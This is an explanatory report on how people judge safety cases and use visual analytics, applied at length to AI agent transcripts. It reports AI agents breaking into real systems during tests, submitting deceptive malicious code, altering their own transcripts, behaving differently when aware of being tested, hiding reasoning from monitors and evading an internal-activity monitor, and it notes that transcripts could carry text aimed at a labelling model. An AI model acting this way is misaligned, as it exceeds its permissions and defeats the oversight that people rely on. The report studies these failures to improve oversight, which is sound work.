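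Every argument has to simplify something, but simplifying can remove the detail that would have exposed a flaw. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, borrows the term "felicitous falsehoods" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for their purpose. The metro map discussed earlier is an example, since it works for choosing a train but not for estimating how long a walk will take. A t-SNE picture may be good enough for choosing which images to open, but not for showing that two kinds of failure are distinct. A safety case that includes such a picture should state what readers may conclude from it.

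Readers are also poor judges of their own understanding. Bloomfield cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer may likewise think they understand a system because the document describing it reads smoothly, and software can now produce such documents faster than anyone can absorb them.

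### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their understanding. They developed the method for decisions about advanced AI, but consider the problem relevant to any safety-critical system. The decision-maker has to understand four things:

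- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence.
- **The system in context:** what the system consists of and where it will operate.
- **The decision:** what it is for, and what happens if it is wrong.
- **The choice of decision:** why the official is considering this option instead of another, such as allowing the car to drive only by day.

Someone could understand the first three perfectly and still answer the wrong question, so Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of decision as a condition that must be met before the rest count.

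The method produces two documents. The Understanding Basis extends the safety case and argues that the available understanding is sufficient for this decision. It covers how the argument connects to evidence, which simplifications it relies on, whether its parts are consistent, and whether it agrees with outside sources. The Personal Understanding Statement is a small safety case about the decision-maker, with the top claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D."

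An official doesn't have to understand everything personally. The statement separates what the official can explain and defend from what they take on trust, and gives reasons for that trust. It also lists what the official doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. An official who can't describe the layers of a neural network may still be able to judge its test results. But if nobody can tell the official whether the test labels are correct, the official may have reason to postpone the decision.

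Barrett and colleagues name five abilities that would show understanding: reasoning, explaining, predicting, challenging and revising. The table applies them to the finding about dark clothing at night, for a safety case that allows a night-time miss rate of up to 12 percent. The detector's night-time miss rate was 10.8 percent.

| Ability | Task for the official | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Say how the detector can meet the limit and still miss 30 percent of one group | Only 200 of the 1,000 people at night wore dark clothing, and it missed just 6 percent of the others |
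| Explain | Describe the weakness to a local resident without using the chart | The car is more likely to overlook you after dark if you wear dark clothes |
| Predict | Estimate the miss rate on winter nights, when 60 percent of people wear dark clothing | $0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 6 = 20.4$ percent, which is over the limit |
| Challenge | Find the error in "30 percent of the misses were people in dark clothing at night" | They were 60 of the 500 misses, or 12 percent |
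| Revise | Say what changes if lightening the clothing in the images doesn't reduce the misses | Low contrast is probably not the cause, but the weakness remains, so consider approving daytime driving only |

Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be especially important to demonstrate. The winter question supports this. An official who remembers only the 10.8 percent figure would expect nothing to change, but one who understands how it arose would see the problem. The answer assumes that the miss rate within each group stays the same. The tasks also test the display. If several officials fail the winter question after seeing a chart of day and night, the safety case needs a chart that also shows clothing.

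### What the two trials showed

Barrett and colleagues tried the method in two scenarios. In the main one, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing the experts and decision-makers at a fictional robotics company. The company wanted an AI coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. The team started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its own use of the model, and found that it didn't transfer to a customer. They then added safeguards to the system and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. They also compared their argument with official guidance on human insiders and found risks they had missed, such as the agent influencing employees.

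For the second trial, a stress test, the team sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. The stakes in that argument are much higher than in the robotics scenario, and there is less direct evidence.

For the robotics company, the team devised tests of the five abilities. In one, the decision-maker must find two or three errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. In another, the decision-maker predicts the effects of six hidden changes and must get at least five right or give good reasons for the answers. Nobody took the tests, so the trials can't show whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass them make better decisions.

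The trials do show that a team can write the documents and that doing so can be useful. Writing them made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves. One member observed that a polished argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. No team spent the same 12 weeks on an ordinary safety case for comparison, and Bloomfield, who developed the original method, helped evaluate it.

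### When readers understand an unsound case

An official who passes all five tests may still be relying on an inadequate safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that a sound safety case must result from risk management throughout the system's life. Engineers identify the hazards, remove those they can, and make harm from the others less likely or less severe. They then record the remaining risk, and someone with the proper authority decides whether to accept it.

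Feakins and colleagues argue that recent safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on tests shortly before release. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not simply because the test aircraft didn't crash. For a pedestrian detector, a sound case would also explain how the developers chose the training images, why another sensor covers the edges of the view, and what they will do if drivers report missed pedestrians.

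They also insist on an explicit argument linking evidence to claim. One published example cites test results as direct support for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those results are enough. A picture of a correctly detected pedestrian, used as evidence that "the detector works at night", would have the same defect, even if it were easy to understand.

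Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that covering the system's whole life makes a safety case longer. A longer document is harder for an official to follow. One solution is to keep the main argument short and put supporting details in separate documents, as long as the main argument still includes the doubts.

### The Nimrod disaster

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot pipe. A recent safety case had found the aircraft safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

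BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's finding that the company left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The inquiry also found that BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and its adviser, QinetiQ, the misleading impression that the work was complete. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

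According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, which quotes the inquiry, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry also criticised the ministry and QinetiQ for not asking intelligent questions, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. For example, they could have asked how many hazards were still open without any special knowledge of aircraft or diagrams, so a clearer presentation alone might not have helped.

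Haddon-Cave is also wary of diagrams. He has seen safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warns of a "false comfort in complexity". He also cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about an "illusion of pictures", in which colourful, hyperlinked diagrams make their makers and viewers overconfident. Visual analytics tools also produce colourful, linked pictures, so they could make an assessor overconfident in the same way.

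### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The Nimrod is a standard example in a wider dispute about safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson's main objection, as summarised in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), is that people who start from the conclusion that a system is safe look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore evidence against it. Visual analytics could make this selective use of evidence easier, because a developer with 15,184 slices to choose from can always find enough reassuring charts to fill a page.

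The bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae describes Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversaries. Peter Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't have the same problem. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the list, sees no difference in how assessors work with and without safety cases, and knows companies that submit the same material either way.

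These are impressions from people who know the assessors, and bias is hard to spot in respected colleagues. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. That doesn't make safety cases worse than the alternatives, since a developer who fills in a checklist also wants the system to pass. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that the risk of bias is a credible criticism, but reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They add that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work either.

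Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but shortening them, involving the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" to shift attention from proving safety to managing danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected risk cases.

Hawkins thinks the process needs to change, and that new notations and tools are unnecessary. In his method, engineers write one level of the argument, then look for challenges to it before they write the next. For example, if they argue that an insulin pump is safe because its makers have dealt with low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, an engineer might ask whether that list of hazards is complete. Independent reviewers later examine the whole case, and the team updates it when the system or its use changes.

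Visual analytics is well suited to a deliberate search for defeaters, meaning evidence against a claim in the safety case. A second analyst could get the same data and tool, with instructions to look for this evidence, starting with the slices of data that the safety case doesn't mention. This analyst should be independent of the developers, who might otherwise list only objections they can already answer.

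### Do diagrams and interactive displays help readers find flaws?

There are plausible reasons to present safety arguments as diagrams. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) notes that free text can be ambiguous and full of distracting cross-references, and that organisations using Goal Structuring Notation report better comprehension. Those reports don't show how many flaws the users would find. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that an explicit, structured argument could help outsiders spot weaknesses in a developer's risk assessment.

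Few experiments seem to measure whether the people who must judge a safety argument can follow it. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds a similar gap in related work. Researchers who propose ways to calculate confidence in a safety case usually give an example with a plausible result instead of running a controlled experiment. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) studies language models as reviewers of safety cases, so it doesn't show what helps human reviewers.

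A good experiment would give assessors a mixture of sound and flawed safety cases and ask which they would accept. One group would read text, another would get text and a diagram, and a third would also be able to explore the data with a visual analytics tool. *GroundWork* (2026) presents an interactive system in which people and language models can inspect and change claims, reasons and rebuttals linked to their sources. A display like this could be a fourth option. Invented results for the first three groups show why the sound cases are necessary:

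| Format | Sound cases accepted | Flawed cases accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Text and diagram | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Text, diagram and interactive data | 80% | 35% | 45 points |

In this example, the interactive data helps assessors tell good cases from bad ones. The diagram only makes every case more persuasive, good or bad, so it would have looked like the best format if the researchers had tested only good cases.

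Some of the flaws should be detectable from the argument itself, such as a miss rate with the wrong denominator, and others only from the data, such as mislabelled images. Interactive access will probably help mainly with flaws in the data. The assessors should also say which flaw they found, because someone who rejects a case for a mistaken reason hasn't understood it.

Half of each group should also get instructions to look for defeaters, to separate the effect of the display from the effect of a more critical attitude. If the instructions helped as much as the interactive data, they would be far easier to provide.

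Such a study would be expensive. Suppose each assessor judges four flawed cases, and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2. The researchers would need about 67 assessors per group, or roughly 200 for the three formats, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrongful acceptance from 50 to 35 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Students would be easier to recruit, but they might miss flaws that experienced assessors would notice, or question things that those assessors would take for granted.

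## Does the method carry over to language models and AI agents?

Analysts can examine language models and AI agents in much the same way as detectors. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web or running code. Software labels and groups the records of what the agent did, and a person examines the unusual ones. Basing a safety claim on the results is harder, because the labels usually come from another language model and because a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

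### What changes

SMIRK's developers could describe its operational design domain in a sentence or two, but a general-purpose language model accepts any text, so its developers can't list the conditions it will operate in. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour varies with the wording of the request. Many tasks have no agreed correct answer, so evaluators compare the model with a person or an older system that nobody certified. If a company builds on another company's model and the supplier updates it, the safety case describes a version that is no longer in use.

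A team can still make a table with one row per agent run and columns for the task, the tools and the outcome, but it is less clear what counts as one failure than in pedestrian detection, where each missed pedestrian has its own row. An agent might make a false assumption early in a run that leads it to write a misleading report hours later, and an analyst who reads only the report may see nothing wrong.

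A transcript of a run contains the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the responses it received. Transcripts can be millions of tokens long, where a token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. A person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years.

A language model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, which a pedestrian detector can't do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push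 Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Only better training would give a reason to expect the same behaviour when the models are in use.

### Turning transcripts into something people can examine

Docent and Inspect Scout use language models to read transcripts. Docent comes from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout works with the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The analyst asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether the agent abandoned a working solution. A model labels each transcript and links to the passages that support the label, so the analyst can check the original text. Docent can also group similar answers.

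In effect, each question adds a column to the table, much as CLIP's labels did for images. The labels need checking for the same reason, and Scout lets users compare them with a human-labelled set.

Rare behaviour makes this check difficult. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the labelling model catches 80 percent of these but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It flags 278 transcripts, 80 correctly and 198 wrongly. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but the 20 missed cases are scattered among the 9,722 unflagged ones. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about one missed case on average, and none about 35 percent of the time. A team that read 500 unflagged transcripts and found no cheating could easily conclude that the model had missed nothing.

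The search can also miss the transcripts that matter most. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set, which Anthropic discovered while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident.

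It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is reassuring. But finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. One with only a 47 percent chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 5 percent of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). The test is weaker still because the search's designers already knew about the four.

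### An overview of 103 papers written by AI

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) applies visual analytics to an agent system's finished papers instead of its transcripts. The system, FARS, proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. It started in February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. AIMC covers the first 103, all of which an automated service, PaperReview.ai, had reviewed and scored.

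AIMC converts the papers into vectors and uses t-SNE to draw them as a map, where colour shows the review score and size shows novelty. A language model extracts the weaknesses named in the reviews, and linked views show which weaknesses occur together and how they change over time. A researcher might start with the distribution of scores, look at the weaknesses of low-scoring papers, check which fields have the most problems, and then choose papers to read.

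Most of the findings depend on the automated reviews:

| Finding | What AIMC added | What came from the automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| About 76 percent of the papers scored between 5 and 6 | The chart | The scores |
| Weak comparisons, missing related work and thin statistics were more common in papers scoring below 5 | The counts and the comparison | The weaknesses and the scores |
| Later papers generally scored higher | The order of the papers | The scores |
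| Later papers spread into emptier parts of the map | The vectors and the t-SNE picture | Nothing |
| A few papers combined high novelty with high "impact" | The novelty score | The "impact", which is the review score |

Pal and Mueller suggest that methodological rigour, more than novelty, separates the stronger papers from the weaker ones. But PaperReview.ai will tend to give a lower score to a paper it flags for missing statistics. The link between flags and scores therefore reflects how the tool grades, and it would appear even if the flags were mistaken. To find out whether the low-scoring papers are worse, researchers would need to repeat some of the experiments or ask human experts to review a sample without seeing the scores.

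The novelty score comes from AIMC itself. For a paper $p$ with a set of keywords $K_p$, it is

$$N(p) = \frac{1}{|K_p|} \sum_{k \in K_p} \frac{1}{f(k)},$$

where $f(k)$ is the number of times keyword $k$ appears in the collection. A paper whose three keywords appear once, twice and 50 times scores $(1 + 0.5 + 0.02)/3 \approx 0.51$. The score measures how unusual a paper's vocabulary is among these 103 papers, so a paper could score well by using an odd name for a common idea. It can't show whether the idea is new to science.

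The finding about the map does not depend on the automated reviewer, but the projection behind it introduces the distortions described earlier. Pal and Mueller expected the papers to form tighter clusters over time but saw them spread out instead. They warn that the map may change with the settings and is not definitive evidence of how the papers relate.

They also say that AIMC doesn't validate the papers' claims, that errors in the papers and the reviews may compound, and that no domain experts have formally evaluated the tool. AIMC may well help a researcher decide what to read first, but a paper with invented results and impeccable statistics could go unnoticed in every view.

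### How METR analysed OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what analysts can learn from the records of such an event. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

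The analysis followed roughly these steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read all the transcripts twelve times, looking each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents.
2. For each relevant entry, it wrote an explanation and gave a rating from 1 to 5 for how important or interesting the entry was.
3. AI agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports with examples.
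4. Other AI agents traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, so that the investigators could reconstruct the order of events.
5. The investigators read selected passages and messages themselves, using navigation tools that marked the key events in each transcript.

METR also charted the messages by hour and by topic. On one chart, it merged two categories because the labelling model often confused them. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time. When METR hid a known time and estimated it from the others, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

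The investigators worked hard to find out what their transcripts were missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors in those transcripts and succeeded for only three. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered around 30 percent of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, in which an AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more.

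METR concludes that the agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. One author out of 100 in the sample was missing from that set, so the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the missing share is about 4.7 percent. This supports "over 95 percent" but hardly "well over", and only if the AI agent identified the authors correctly.

The labels were less reliable than the coverage. The first search for deception missed that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. A later search aimed at tampering found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, but missed some known cases. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, and METR couldn't rule out subtler ones.

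The AI-written summaries had a different problem. One agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the summary didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI agent to review the case, it replied that the first summary might have overstated the concern. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The same model also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that it was misleading the investigators.

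An analyst can catch such errors by checking a summary against the original text, but METR could do this for only a small part of the material. Its AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches. Even so, METR says an investigation like this would not have been possible in the time available without AI.

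These limits affect claims that something never happened more than claims that it did, because the former depend on how often the labelling model would have flagged it. For instance, METR found no agent that acted on the idea of warning a person, but it didn't measure how many such warnings its search would have caught. The finding that agents altered transcripts is strong, because anyone with access can open the 96 examples.

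Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as critical to security. Current models still seem bad at hiding misbehaviour, but a visual analytics tool would be a natural target for a model that was better at it. For example, a transcript could contain text meant to influence the model that labels it. An analyst who followed the link back to the original text would then be reading a passage that the agent had written with its readers in mind.

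### Looking inside the model

Evidence from a model's internals could be used to check what agents write, but METR had none in this case. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91 pages. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

An attribution graph is an interactive display of a model's internal computation. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, describes the underlying method, circuit tracing, as following the "step-by-step" computation behind the response to a single prompt. Researchers first train a substitute for parts of the model. Its units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable things, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, the software then calculates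 how much each active feature $s$ contributes to a later feature $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the first feature is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection for that prompt. The software discards the weakest contributions and draws the rest as a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer. A researcher can click on a feature to see passages that activate it, name it, and group it with similar features.

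In one example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones inside the real model, and it answered "Sacramento". This experiment is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, just as lightening the clothes in an image tests the contrast explanation better than looking at dark images does.

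The graphs have limits. The substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so each graph contains error nodes for the parts of the computation it can't explain. It also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, and sometimes that is what a researcher wants to understand. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also explains only one word of output, and an agent's transcript may contain millions.

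Other displays are simpler. The Transformer Circuits Thread also lists HeadVis, a 2026 tool for exploring attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which turns the activity at an intermediate layer into words for the concepts the model represents there. The original averages the effects of small changes over many positions in a text. The new version first clusters the activity, mostly to discard clusters that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. The filtering makes the display easier to read, but the model may still represent concepts that aren't listed.

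Internal evidence has already changed how people read at least one safety test. Henry describes Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took a harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit one. In more than 80 of them, it stated that it suspected a test. Researchers looked for directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, and steered the activity away from them. The model then expressed less suspicion. It took harmful actions in 0 to 5 percent of cases under most settings, and in up to 8 or 9 percent with some directions. Steering in random directions had neither effect, which suggests that general disruption didn't cause the result.

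The test score should have prompted caution even without this experiment. No failures in 100 independent trials would put the failure rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if only the runs without stated suspicion count, there are at most 20, and the limit rises to at least about 14 percent. Even that limit assumes the model had no unstated suspicion in those runs.

Anthropic's researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11 percent. Still, the experiment shows that the zero rate came partly from the model's awareness of the test. Reading the transcripts could suggest this explanation, but the researchers had to intervene inside the model to test it.

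### What the evidence adds to safety claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, makes eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that is still unknown is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it, concerning earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Another main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Evidence for that claim goes out of date with each more capable model, and Anthropic lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that awareness of being tested might be more common than it believes.

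Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic later described for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

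Reviewers who see only a developer's report can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in it. But they can't open the transcripts behind a result or try a different search, so they have to trust the labels, even if the developer presents them clearly.

A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks of AI systems automating research and development. METR had much more access for this review, including to extensive data that Anthropic hasn't published. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

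The four uses of visual findings described earlier also apply to transcripts and internal evidence:

| Job | Example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hazard | METR found 96 transcripts that agents had altered | Strong, since people with access can check the examples |
| Show a gap in the data | Anthropic's first search missed a set of tests with internet access | Strong, since the missing transcripts turned up |
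| Support a diagnosis | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness brought back some harmful actions | Moderate, since it is an experiment but concerns one model in artificial scenarios |
| Check a repair | Newer models behaved better in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | Weak, since awareness of the test could explain it |

As with detectors, this evidence is more useful for refuting a safety claim than for supporting one, because nobody knows how often the searches would find a dangerous tendency.

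Developers now want more from internal evidence, partly because transcripts may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and, over the past year, has given more weight to research that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor models' internal activity directly and help investigate the causes of incidents.

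In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. In a passage Henry quotes, they write that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, which are the conditions agents work in.

A safety case that relies on a monitor of a model's internal activity would need evidence that the monitor works. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced one such monitor's detection rate to zero, although they had access to the monitor or control over the model's training. A developer could plant known misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitor detects. The developer would have to repeat the test on each new model and include cases in which the model's written reasoning shows no sign of the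 misbehaviour.
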